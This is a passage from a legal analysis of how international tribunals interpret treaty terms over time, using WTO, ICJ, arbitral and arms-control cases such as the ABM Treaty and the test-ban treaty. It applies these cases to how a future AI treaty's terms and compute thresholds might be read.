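"Commerce" could work in the same way. If in 1858 the word already meant any activity carried on for money, and people applied it only to goods because nothing else came up, paid tourism falls under the old meaning. If it meant only trade in goods, Milanovic sees no reason why a later change in usage should expand Costa Rica's rights. He asks what would happen to those rights if "commerce" one day came to mean something unrelated to trade. He admits that the two situations can be hard to tell apart,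 and may be in the San Juan dispute.

The distinction affects what a government has to prove. A government that wants to apply an old meaning to a new object must show that the object has the features the meaning requires. Russia made this type of argument when it complained that American armed drones were cruise missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. A government that relies on a new meaning must also show that the parties agreed to let the meaning change, or persuade a court to presume that they did. Applying an old meaning is usually easier, and most of the rulings that lawyers cite as evolutionary do so at least in part.

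Even a flexible category has limits. In 1989 an arbitral tribunal interpreted a maritime boundary agreement that France and Portugal had made in 1960 for what are now Senegal and Guinea-Bissau. According to Guillaume, the tribunal held that the agreement did not divide the two countries' exclusive economic zones, because such zones did not exist in 1960. It held that the agreement did divide the continental shelf as later law defined it, because the concept of the shelf already existed in 1960 and it was already possible that the shelf's limit would move seawards.

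### New science: turtles as "exhaustible" resources

In *US–Shrimp* (1998), scientific knowledge had changed more than the language had. The United States restricted shrimp imports from countries that had not adopted certain policies to protect sea turtles. It defended the restriction under an exception in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for the conservation of "exhaustible natural resources". India, Pakistan and Thailand replied that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals, because "exhaustible" would be superfluous if the phrase covered every natural resource. They also cited the drafting history, in which delegates had mentioned manganese.

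The WTO Appellate Body gave two kinds of reason for refusing to confine the exception to minerals and other non-living resources. First, it observed that the text did not mention minerals, and that modern biology shows how a species that can reproduce may still die out. This reasoning keeps the meaning of "exhaustible" fixed and applies it with better knowledge of turtles. Second, it called "natural resources" a generic term that was "by definition, evolutionary", a phrase it took from *Namibia*. It cited later treaties that refer to living resources, including the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which the United States had not signed. It concluded that it was "too late in the day" to read the exception so narrowly.

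The Appellate Body could have reached the same result without treating the term's meaning as evolving. Two GATT panels had already treated fish as exhaustible resources in the 1980s, and the Appellate Body found nothing in the drafting history to show that the drafters had wanted to exclude living things. Governments had also adopted the 1947 wording again in 1994, as part of a WTO treaty whose preamble endorses sustainable development, so an interpreter looking only for the parties' intention at signature could have started from 1994 and still included turtles. The United States lost the case anyway, because it had applied the restriction in a discriminatory way.

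### New machines: railways, online music and flat screens

The *Iron Rhine* arbitration (2005) concerned engineering that nobody could have foreseen when the treaty was signed. The 1839 treaty separating Belgium and the Netherlands allowed Belgium to extend a road or canal across Dutch territory towards Germany, entirely at its own expense. The two countries later agreed on a railway instead, which opened in the 1870s and fell out of regular use in 1991. Belgium then asked to reopen it for 43 trains a day, each 700 metres long and able to travel at 100 kilometres an hour. The Netherlands replied that the work required amounted to a new railway, for which Belgium had to pay. Belgium said that the line already existed and that the Netherlands had to maintain it.

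The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal acknowledged that no generic term was at issue, only "new technical developments" in how the railway operated and how much it could carry. The negotiators of 1839 could not have foreseen electrification or modern track, or their cost. The tribunal still preferred an evolutionary reading because that reading kept the treaty effective. The article's purpose was commercial transit, with no time limit, and a right to run only the trains of the 1870s would have had little commercial value. In support, the tribunal cited a Dutch court that had applied an 1884 convention on submarine telegraph cables to telephone cables, which had not yet been developed in 1884.

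The tribunal did not give Belgium the terms it wanted for modernising the railway. It held that the upgraded railway was not a "new line", but that the conditions in the 1839 treaty, including those on cost, still applied to the upgrade. The Netherlands had to pay for restoring the line to its 1991 condition. The tribunal divided the cost of the upgrade according to the balance between the two countries' rights and burdens in the original article, and made them share equally the cost of a tunnel through the Meinweg nature reserve. Among these cases, *Iron Rhine* gives the most support to a government that cannot point to a generic word, but the tribunal was adapting an existing right on an agreed route and did not have to decide whether a new machine counted as a railway.

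*China–Publications* (2009) came closer to the problem that an AI treaty would raise. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it committed under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) to open "sound recording distribution services" to foreign companies. The United States said the phrase included delivering music online, while China said it covered only physical products such as CDs.

The panel that first heard the case checked what was technically possible when China made the commitment. *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) sets out the panel's reasoning. The panel accepted that if a service was proven to be technically impossible or commercially unknown at the time, this could, in principle, count as a circumstance of the treaty's conclusion under Article 32. But it found that companies were already selling music electronically by 1998, and that China knew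 this and was adapting its own law.

On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body found support for the American reading mainly in the rest of China's list. Dictionary definitions of "distribution" covered both tangible and intangible things. A separate part of the list already covered the distribution of physical goods, so China would not have needed another entry for CDs. A neighbouring entry on videos included entertainment software. China argued that the plural "videos" must refer to countable objects such as tapes, but the Appellate Body replied that video files are just as countable. It saw no need to limit itself to dictionaries from the time China joined, and doubted that the meaning of "videos" had changed since then.

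This ruling is good authority for applying a broad word to a technology that was new but already in use when the treaty was signed. It is weaker authority for a technology that did not yet exist, because the panel had found that the technology in this case existed at signature.

A WTO panel faced a similar problem with hardware in *EC–IT Products* (2010). Under the 1996 Information Technology Agreement, governments had abolished tariffs on a list of products, some of which they described in words. The EC later charged duties of 14 per cent on some flat-panel monitors, 13.9 per cent on some set-top boxes and 6 per cent on some machines that print, scan, copy and fax. It argued that added functions took these products outside the list. For example, some monitors could display pictures from video equipment as well as computers, and some boxes could record television programmes. The United States,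 Japan and Taiwan challenged the duties, and the panel ruled against the EC on all three product groups.

The 1996 deal described flat-panel displays as including liquid-crystal, plasma "and other technologies", so a new kind of screen could qualify without any change in what the words meant. The deal also provided for periodic meetings to decide whether technological developments called for additions to the list. A review clause like this gives a government some basis for arguing that new products need new negotiations. But a product that already fits an existing description does not need to be added, and the clause did not justify the EC's duties.

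### Definitions based on effects

UNCLOS defines marine pollution by its effects: humans pollute when they directly or indirectly introduce "substances or energy" into the marine environment that cause harm or are likely to. When a group of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what duties states had under UNCLOS to deal with climate change, the tribunal first had to decide whether greenhouse gas emissions met this definition.

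In its advisory opinion of May 2024, the tribunal applied each element of the definition to greenhouse gas emissions. Carbon dioxide is a substance, and the heat that greenhouse gases trap is energy. Human activities release the gases, and the ocean absorbs much of the carbon dioxide and most of the extra heat. The consequences include acidification and damage to marine life. The tribunal concluded unanimously that these emissions are marine pollution, so states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them.

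The 1982 drafters defined "pollution" by criteria and listed no pollutants, so the tribunal could keep their definition and rely on climate science to show that greenhouse gases met it. Such a definition lasts well, but it also makes a treaty's future obligations hard to predict. Governments that joined UNCLOS with oil spills and dumping in mind took on duties that now extend to emissions from power stations and cars.

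In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its own advisory opinion on climate change. It agreed that greenhouse gas emissions can be marine pollution and gave great weight to the tribunal's reading of UNCLOS, though it was not obliged to follow it. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but a future court would find it hard to ignore two that agree. The Court's opinion also shows how the parties to a treaty can change what it requires. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court treated later decisions of the conference of the parties as a subsequent agreement and held that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary goal. Because governments had agreed to this change, the Court did not have to presume what they had intended in 2015.

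### China's objection and the reply

In *China–Publications*, China also objected that it had not consented to the wider reading. Governments open their services markets gradually under GATS, through successive rounds of negotiation. China argued that reading a commitment by the later meaning of its words would expand it without the government's agreement. Skotnikov had made much the same point about Nicaragua and its river.

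The Appellate Body answered that "sound recording" and "distribution" were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". It added that WTO members had taken on continuing obligations for an indefinite period. If each commitment kept the meaning it had when it was made, identical words would bind members differently depending on when they had joined, which the Appellate Body thought would make commitments unpredictable. *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* had already inferred from the panel's approach that a government that made its commitments in the negotiations that created the WTO, before online music became a business, might have fewer obligations than China under the same wording.

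This reply explains why fixed meanings would be inconvenient in a treaty with many members, but it does not establish that China consented. The facts of the case answer the objection better. China knew that companies were already selling music online. Its negotiators also knew how to write a restriction, since China's list required foreign distributors to form joint ventures with Chinese partners, but they did not limit the commitment to physical products. A government has little reason to complain if it could have excluded a known technology and did not. China's objection would be much stronger if the technology had been unforeseeable and the commitment had been a narrow concession in return for something specific.

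### How far an AI term could stretch

If a treaty with no end date regulates "AI systems" without defining them, a tribunal would probably apply it to systems built with techniques invented after the parties signed. This prediction rests on Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention, the presumption in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, and the Appellate Body's treatment of generic terms in *China–Publications*. The tribunal might not need the presumption, because a new kind of system could fall under the original meaning of the words, as greenhouse gases fell under the definition of pollution.

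The prediction would change if the treaty defined AI by naming particular techniques, or if it applied only to systems on a list that the parties could amend only by agreement. A short fixed term would also weaken the prediction, because the ICJ based its presumption on a treaty's very long or continuing duration. Governments that sign for five years can expect to renegotiate the wording before it is badly out of date.

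Numbers are less flexible than generic words. If a treaty set a compute threshold, meaning a limit or trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a tribunal would be unlikely to change the figure because chips or algorithms had improved. None of these cases supports doing so. In *Iron Rhine*, the nearest precedent, the tribunal adapted a treaty to unforeseen engineering to keep it effective, but it did not alter an agreed figure. Relative words such as "frontier" raise a different problem, because they refer to the state of the art at some date and the treaty may not specify that date.

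Governments that expect to disagree later can reduce the uncertainty by stating whether a term covers future systems. Otherwise, a government that wants to exclude a later system will have to argue from the rest of the text and from what the negotiators knew at the time. The *China–Publications* panel was willing to consider evidence of what negotiators knew, but China lost on that point because the evidence showed that its negotiators had known about online music.

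## What can the negotiating record settle?

China lost the argument over online music partly because of what its negotiators knew before they signed. Governments often also cite the negotiating record to show what a treaty's drafters meant by a word. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention treats that record as a supplementary means of interpretation, and how much it settles depends on what it contains and who has seen it.

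### What counts, and for how much

Le Bouthillier (2011), in *Article 32 Supplementary means of interpretation*, lists what interpreters generally accept as preparatory work: official minutes, drafts, delegates' statements, diplomatic exchanges, and uncontested explanations by the chair of a drafting committee. A draft by independent experts may also qualify if it clearly influenced the final wording, but documents written after the treaty's adoption do not. If the negotiators of an AI treaty took a definition from a scientific panel's draft, the panel's explanation of that definition could therefore become evidence.

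Deciding how much weight a document deserves is harder. Shirlow and Waibel (2021), in *A Sliding Scale Approach to Travaux in Treaty Interpretation*, suggest that an interpreter consider a wide range of material and weigh each item by what it reveals about the parties' joint intention. By that measure, one delegate's speech carries little weight, because the other governments may have ignored it. A chair's uncontested statement carries more, since every delegation present could have objected. Understandings that all delegations adopt in a report, as in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, should carry more still. Drafts from the last days of a negotiation tend to carry more weight than early ones, but delegations often reach their final compromises in informal meetings where nobody takes minutes.

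A rejected proposal can be ambiguous evidence of what a treaty means, because negotiators may drop wording that they oppose, that they think the text already covers, or that they have no time to settle. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1995), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether minutes signed in 1990 allowed one of the two states to bring their territorial dispute to the Court alone. The negotiators had abandoned a draft that expressly allowed this, and Bahrain inferred that the two states had to act together. The Court replied that the final text did not require joint action either, so dropping the wording that favoured Qatar did not prove Bahrain's case. The Court also warned that the record was fragmentary, though Judge Schwebel, in dissent, thought it was good enough to rely on.

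The tribunal in *Churchill Mining* (2014) was bolder. Two mining companies had brought claims against Indonesia, one of them under a 1976 treaty with Britain that said the host state "shall assent" to arbitration. Indonesia argued that this was not consent in advance. One of its own drafts had offered unconditional advance consent, but the final text did not. The tribunal still found consent, reasoning that Indonesia had evidently had no difficulty with the idea and that negotiators on both sides seemed indifferent to the change in wording. Shirlow and Waibel object that if both sides were indifferent, the tribunal had no basis for resolving the point in the investor's favour. A month after the decision, Indonesia announced that it would terminate all 67 of its bilateral investment treaties, and commentators linked the two events.

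The tribunal in that case nearly decided without any negotiating record. Both parties had looked for the documents and failed to find them. During its deliberations, the tribunal learned of an unpublished award in another dispute, in which Indonesia had filed them.

### Does the Convention really subordinate the record?

Most international lawyers believe that a fairly clear text prevails over a negotiating record that contradicts it. Mortenson (2013), in *The Travaux of Travaux*, argues that the negotiators of the Vienna Convention did not agree to this rule. Mortenson examined published and archival drafting records and found that delegates expected interpreters to consult the negotiating record in any seriously contested case.

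On this account, an interpreter can use the negotiating record for four purposes: to resolve an ambiguity or avoid an absurdity under Article 32, to establish a special meaning under Article 31(4), or to confirm a reading. Confirmation matters most for Mortenson's argument, because an interpreter can always check a reading against the record, and the record may contradict it. A contradiction may reveal an ambiguity, a special meaning or an absurdity that the interpreter had missed, and the interpreter must then give effect to what the record shows.

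The main evidence against Mortenson is the defeat of the American amendment of 1968, which would have given the negotiating record the same status as the text. Mortenson replies that delegates voted against it because they rejected the theory of its sponsor, Myres McDougal, who wanted interpreters to promote public policy, not because they opposed using drafting history. In 1969 Poland suggested deleting the reference to confirmation, arguing that a clear text needs none. Several speakers immediately objected, Poland withdrew the suggestion, and the conference adopted Article 32 by 101 votes to none.

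But some of the evidence Mortenson collected supports the orthodox view. Humphrey Waldock, who led the International Law Commission's work on the articles, said in 1966 that it was essential to discourage a party from using preparatory work to dispute a result reached under Article 31. He later explained that the Commission had chosen "confirm" over "verify" because "verify" would have brought preparatory work close to the first stage of interpretation. Mortenson takes the 1966 remark to be aimed at McDougal's school, which is possible but not the most natural reading of the words.

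Linderfalk (2014), in *Is the Vienna Convention Hostile to Drafting History?*, disputes the assumption that interpreters look for what the original negotiators intended. Under Article 31(3), later practice must show the agreement of all the parties, including those that joined after the negotiations, so the relevant intention must be that of the present parties. Linderfalk also regards this intention as a construct. Interpreters assume that the parties wrote rationally and consistently, but can never verify what the parties had in mind, if anything. On this view, the negotiating record is no closer to the truth than the text is, and an argument from Article 31 is often stronger than one from the record.

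Linderfalk also doubts that the Convention's own drafting history is the right way to interpret Article 32, its rule on drafting history. Mortenson reasonably replies that even the strictest reading of Article 32 allows drafting history to resolve an ambiguity, and that lawyers' long disagreement over "confirm" suggests the word is ambiguous.

Mortenson is more convincing on whether interpreters may consult the negotiating record than on how much weight it carries. Le Bouthillier finds that tribunals mostly cite the record to confirm a reading and very rarely admit that Article 31 left a meaning ambiguous. Some writers suspect that judges persuaded by the record revise their analysis of the text without saying so. In practice, a government with a helpful record still needs a word in the treaty that can have the meaning it wants.

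### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. Each side's fear of retaliation was supposed to deter it from a nuclear attack, and a nationwide missile defence could have removed that fear. The treaty therefore prohibited such defences. Four of its provisions later came into dispute:

- **Article II** defined an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It then described such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
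- **Article III** banned the deployment of ABM systems except at two fixed, land-based sites in each country, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one.
- **Article V** banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems and components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.
- **Agreed Statement D** concerned future ABM systems "based on other physical principles". If these appeared, with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two countries would discuss specific limits and agree on them by amending the treaty.

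The heads of the two delegations initialled Statement D on the day of signature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces it with the other understandings.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced in a television interview that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had reached this conclusion after a two-and-a-half-week study. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but said SDI would keep to the old one for the time being.

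*The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) explains that the whole dispute depended on Article II. Sofaer read the article's list of interceptors, launchers and radars as complete. On his reading, a space laser was not an "ABM system", so Article V did not apply to it and only Statement D restricted it, by requiring agreement before deployment. On the traditional reading, an ABM system was anything that countered strategic missiles, and the list described the technology of 1972, so Article V banned the testing of space lasers too.

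### Two accounts of one secret record

Sofaer conceded that the traditional reading of Article II was plausible. He argued against it using the classified negotiating record, which he said showed that Soviet negotiators had refused American proposals to ban the development and testing of new technologies. Senators could not check this at first. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986), they spent many months extracting the documents from the administration.

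Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, published his own studies in 1987 and found Sofaer's analyses in "serious error". Supporters of the traditional reading argued that the Soviet negotiators' resistance to some American proposals concerned deployment at the fixed sites that Article III allowed. In 1972 an anti-missile laser would have needed a huge installation on the ground, so fixed sites were where the technology seemed likely to matter. On this account, the Soviet side had accepted the ban on mobile and space-based systems whatever their technology.

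Sofaer had also claimed that the Nixon administration's statements to the Senate in 1972 supported the broad reading. Most of those statements were public, and critics soon found that he had left out or misdescribed important ones. He admitted that this part of his review had been "incomplete", the Los Angeles Times reported in *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*. Nunn acknowledged "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record. Sofaer then argued that a president could disregard many of the explanations the Senate received before approving a treaty.

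This alarmed the Senate more than the argument about lasers had. In 1987 Congress barred SDI tests that went beyond the traditional reading. The Senate also demanded the entire negotiating record of the new INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The record was so large that a writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) doubted any senator had reviewed it. The Senate approved the treaty on the condition that presidents follow the interpretation shared with the Senate at ratification, unless Congress agreed to a change. One senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that both sides' use of the ABM record had "resolved nothing".

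### Both readings under the Vienna Convention

No court ruled on the dispute, but a court applying Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention as customary international law would probably have preferred the traditional reading.

On the text, Sofaer's reading makes the word "currently" nearly redundant. If the negotiators had wanted a closed list, they could have written "consisting of" alone. "System" is also a generic term, and the treaty had unlimited duration, so the presumption in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* would support reading the term to cover later technology.

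Sofaer's best argument was that Statement D seems redundant if Article II already covered future technologies, because Article III would then already have banned their deployment. Statement D is part of the treaty's context under Article 31(2)(a) because both governments agreed to it in connection with the treaty's conclusion. But it calls these future devices "ABM systems", which Sofaer said they were not. It also begins by referring to Article III, which suggests that it concerned the permitted fixed sites. And it was not wholly redundant, because it gave a rough test for when a new device counted as a component, based on whether the device could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar.

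The treaty's purpose also supports the traditional reading. De Tar accepts that the broad reading is plausible on the words alone, but finds it hard to believe that two governments would ban nationwide defences and leave every future technology open to development and testing. Both governments also followed the traditional reading in their statements and conduct until 1985. The United States then changed its position, but this could not count as subsequent practice establishing a new meaning, because the Soviet Union rejected the change.

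A tribunal that agreed with all this would have used the negotiating record only for confirmation. If it had found Article II ambiguous, it could have used the record to decide, but it would have faced the same conflicting passages as Sofaer and Nunn. The statements to the Senate are not preparatory work, because officials made them after signature. Le Bouthillier suggests that such documents can still be supplementary means of interpretation, particularly when they contradict the state that produced them. The Senate statements would therefore have hurt the American case for the broad reading more than similar statements supporting that reading could have helped it.

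### A boundary in numbers

In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the traditional reading was correct. By then another gap in Article II had become more urgent. The article covered defences against "strategic" missiles but did not define the word, and both the United States and Russia were working on defences against shorter-range missiles. If those defences were good enough, they might also stop strategic missiles.

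The negotiating record contained no boundary, so the governments negotiated one. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements. A defence whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to tests of faster interceptors, but the parties left each government to judge whether a system that respected them was lawful. The parties also banned space-based interceptors for defence against shorter-range missiles.

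The numbers settled the easier cases but left the most capable interceptors in dispute. They also never took legal effect. Congress had required in 1994 that agreements modifying the ABM Treaty go to the Senate, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* emphasised, and President Clinton never submitted these agreements. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

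### "Sporting"

In *US–Gambling* (2005), by contrast, documents from the negotiations decided the meaning of a word. Companies in Antigua and Barbuda sold online betting to Americans, and Antigua argued that American laws against this violated a commitment under the WTO's services agreement. The United States had opened its market in "other recreational services (except sporting)". It argued that "sporting" included gambling, a meaning found in some English dictionaries, and that it had therefore made no commitment on betting.

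The other evidence was a 1991 list of service sectors and 1993 guidelines on how to write commitments, both by the secretariat of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor. The list linked its headings to a UN product classification, which puts sporting services in one category and gambling in another, under "other recreational services". The United States had taken its headings from the list but omitted the UN's code numbers.

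The panel that first heard the case treated both documents as context under Article 31(2). The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, because the fact that governments had requested and used the documents did not make them an agreement among the governments or an instrument they had accepted as related to the treaty. It then found that the American entry was still ambiguous after applying Article 31, and turned to the same two documents under Article 32. Le Bouthillier notes that few tribunals have made such a finding of ambiguity. The guidelines had advised governments to define their terms if they wanted to depart from the usual classification, and the United States had not done so. It had also stated, in a cover note to one of its draft schedules, that its entries matched the 1991 list except where it noted otherwise. The Appellate Body concluded that "sporting" did not include gambling and that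 the United States had opened its market to gambling.

The United States insisted that it had never intended to make this commitment, and in 2007 it began the procedure for withdrawing it. Its private intention had not helped it in the case, because the documents all the negotiators had used supported the opposite reading.

The Harmonized System counted as context in *Chicken Cuts* because WTO members had agreed to negotiate from it. The 1991 list in *US–Gambling* differed only narrowly, but it was treated as a supplementary means of interpretation. That distinction did not affect the result in *US–Gambling*. It would matter if a treaty's wording were clear, because supplementary means could not then displace that wording. A glossary that AI negotiators merely had available, without agreeing to negotiate from it, would be a supplementary means too.

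### "Nuclear explosion"

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. The missing definition matters for very small experiments. In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a hydronuclear experiment, the chain reaction starts but may release no more energy than a few pounds of TNT.

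Early in the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to keep some small tests but disagreed about how small. The United States favored a limit of about four pounds of TNT, and Russia preferred about ten tons. In August 1995 France and then the United States announced that they would accept a ban with no threshold. Britain and Russia followed that autumn, and in 1996 China gave up its demand for an exception for peaceful explosions. The negotiators then used wording close to that of the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Under the resulting agreement, known as the zero-yield understanding, hydronuclear experiments are illegal but subcritical ones are allowed.

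No document that all the parties adopted contains this understanding. An interpreter has to piece it together from the leaders' announcements, statements by negotiators in Geneva, and the analysis that President Clinton sent to the Senate in 1997. According to that analysis, the United States had considered a definition unnecessary and probably problematic. In 1999 the chief American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, testified that Russia and the other nuclear powers had committed themselves to banning hydronuclear experiments. The Senate rejected the treaty the same month.

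The zero-yield reading is still stronger under the Vienna Convention. The word "any" in the treaty rules out a threshold, but it does not show whether a reaction equivalent to a few pounds of TNT is an "explosion". The statements of 1995 and 1996 help answer that question, as preparatory work or as circumstances of the treaty's conclusion, because they were public and came from the governments that had wanted exceptions. The statements of 1997 and 1999 carry less weight because they came later and only from the United States.

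A tribunal is unlikely to test this soon because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and several have not ratified it, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, a state that has signed it is only required to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose.

American officials have accused both Russia and China of testing. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia had carried out tests that produced nuclear yield. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and days later he said in an interview that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary said the tests under discussion would be "noncritical". In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the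 Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields of hundreds of tons. China denied it. The organisation that monitors the ban said its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test explosion that day. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, so it could have missed a much smaller one.

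Of these accusations, the one about a test of hundreds of tons is about cheating, because such a test would be an explosion on any reading of the treaty. Only the charges about tiny yields could reflect a different reading, and Russia and China have responded by denying illegal tests rather than claiming a right to conduct small ones. Secret tests could not change the treaty's meaning, because they show no agreement between the parties. Open testing by several nuclear powers, without protest from the others, would do much more to weaken the zero-yield reading.

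An AI treaty could leave a similar gap if it banned a kind of training or testing without saying how small an experiment had to be to be exempt. If the leading AI powers had all publicly described the same limit before signing, a tribunal that found the text ambiguous would probably adopt that limit under Article 32, as the Appellate Body adopted the classification in *US–Gambling*. A contrary statement by one of those governments would make this less likely, and so would secrecy. Le Bouthillier considers it unfair to use preparatory work against a state that joined later and could not see it, so an understanding that existed only in classified exchanges might not count against later members.

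## How do parties settle or update a technical term without a court?

The nuclear powers largely settled what "nuclear explosion" meant before they signed the test-ban treaty. Parties can also agree on a meaning after a treaty is in force, through a subsequent agreement or subsequent practice, and Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to take such agreement into account. Gardiner says a clear agreement between the parties is usually the strongest element in interpretation, and finds it hard to name a case in which other considerations outweighed one. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the parties agreed, and that they were interpreting the treaty rather than rewriting it.

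### What counts as an agreement on meaning

The International Law Commission answered these questions in 13 conclusions adopted in 2018. The parties' later agreement or practice counts only if they have used it to take a position on what the treaty means. A temporary practical arrangement does not count, and neither does an agreement not to apply a provision for a while.

The weight of an agreement depends on how clear and specific it is. The weight of subsequent practice also depends on whether and how the parties repeat it. The WTO Appellate Body has asked for a "concordant, common and consistent" series of acts, while the International Court of Justice has been more flexible.

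The way governments apply a treaty can make its rules stricter or looser. The 1944 convention on civil aviation does not appear to require charter flights to get permission before landing on the way to their destination, but governments have demanded it for so long that lawyers now read the convention as requiring it. The 1961 convention on diplomatic relations protects embassy cars from search and seizure, but governments generally accept that the police may tow one that is illegally parked.

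Courts do not readily infer agreement from silence. In *Chicken Cuts*, the Appellate Body held that access to another country's published court judgment was not the same as accepting it. If a government publishes its national definition of an AI term and other governments do not protest, it therefore cannot assume that they have accepted the definition.

Agreement is easier to establish when there are only two parties. Gardiner describes a Canadian tax case about a lump-sum pension, which depended on a treaty with the United States. The US Treasury had published a technical explanation of the treaty, with worked examples, and Canada's finance department had confirmed that it reflected the negotiators' understandings. The Canadian court used the explanation to interpret the treaty. The parties to a bilateral AI agreement could clarify it in the same way, with one drafting an explanation and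 the other confirming it in writing.

### Conferences and expert bodies

For treaties with many members, the conference of the parties is the usual place to agree on a term's meaning. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but does not specify what they must be capable of harming. In 1991 its review conference specified that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. The International Law Commission cites this as a decision that can embody a subsequent agreement.

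But consensus can conceal disagreement. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste provides that an amendment enters into force when three-quarters of the parties "who accepted" it have ratified, but does not make clear which parties to count. In 2011 the conference decided by consensus to count those that had been parties when it adopted the amendment. Japan joined the consensus but stated for the record that it preferred to count current parties and was accepting the other method only in this instance. At a 2002 meeting on the biodiversity convention, Australia formally objected to guidelines on invasive species, and the president declared them adopted anyway. A decision adopted without agreement in substance may still be a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32.

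Parties sometimes interpret a treaty only by implication, through a decision they adopt. In 2010 the parties to the tobacco control convention adopted a list of taxes and licence fees that governments might use to pay for regulating tobacco products. Governments did not have to use any of these options, but by adopting the list the parties implicitly agreed that each one was compatible with the convention. If the parties to an AI treaty adopted a list of acceptable safety tests, a government that used one of them could argue that the parties had implicitly agreed it was compatible with the treaty.

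The Commission's conclusion on conferences does not cover meetings that are organs of an international organisation, such as those of the WTO and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under a separate conclusion on the treaties that set up such organisations, an interpreter may consider the organisation's own practice as well as its members', subject to any special rules the organisation has.

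Expert bodies, such as the committees that monitor human rights treaties, can change their readings of a treaty. In 2003 the UN Human Rights Committee abandoned a position on the death penalty that it had held for about ten years, citing a broadening international consensus in favour of abolition. Governments do not have to follow such a change. In *Kasikili/Sedudu*, a state had not reacted to a joint expert commission's findings. The International Court of Justice found that this did not establish an agreement, because both governments had treated the experts' work as preparation for a political decision. The findings of a scientific panel under an AI treaty would probably have the same limited effect, unless the treaty gave them greater effect or the parties endorsed them.

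### Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

Amending a treaty usually requires ratification, often with a vote in each national parliament, but governments can agree on an interpretation at a single meeting. This gives them a reason to describe a change as an interpretation.

The Vienna Convention does not settle whether parties can modify a treaty by practice alone. The 1966 draft contained an article allowing this, but the Vienna conference deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many writers concluded that the delegates had merely left the question open. International courts have since mostly avoided finding that practice modified a treaty, although the International Court of Justice has accepted readings that are hard to reconcile with the text when the parties' practice supported them.

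How far parties can go in updating a term also depends on the treaty. In 2010, the European Court of Human Rights found strong indications that European governments had amended the exception for executions in the European Convention on Human Rights. It relied on their practice and their near-universal acceptance of a protocol banning the death penalty. The WTO is stricter because its rules forbid tribunals to add to or reduce members' obligations. In a dispute over bananas, its Appellate Body held that an agreement on how to apply a commitment could not extend one that was due to expire.

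By that reasoning, if an AI treaty stated a compute threshold as a number, its parties could not change the number by "interpreting" it. They could more plausibly agree on how to count the operations, for example whether to include those used to generate training data. This prediction rests on Article 31(3)(a) and the bananas ruling, and it would change if the treaty gave the conference power to revise the number.

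### "Reasonable interval"

Two WTO cases from 2012 show how much an agreed interpretation can achieve. In the first, *US–Clove Cigarettes*, Indonesia challenged an American law that banned clove cigarettes but not menthol ones. The law took effect three months after publication. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires a "reasonable interval" between publication and entry into force, so that foreign producers can adapt, but does not specify its length.

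In Doha in November 2001, trade ministers had decided by consensus that the phrase normally meant at least six months, unless waiting that long would defeat a regulation's legitimate aims. Indonesia argued that this decision was binding. The United States replied that it was at most a supplementary means of interpretation.

The WTO Appellate Body accepted neither position. WTO members can adopt binding interpretations by a three-quarters majority, but only on a recommendation from the council that oversees the relevant agreement. It found no evidence of such a recommendation and refused to overlook the requirement, so the decision did not qualify. The Appellate Body still held that the decision was a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a), because ministers had adopted it after the treaty and it referred to the exact phrase in dispute. Its wording, "shall be understood to mean", also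 expressed a shared understanding rather than a hope.

The six-month period changed what each side had to prove, though it did not replace the treaty's words. Once Indonesia had shown that the interval was shorter than six months, the United States had to justify it. The United States lost on this point because it did not show that the matter was urgent, that producers could adapt faster, or that waiting would have defeated the law's purpose, any of which could have justified the shorter interval.

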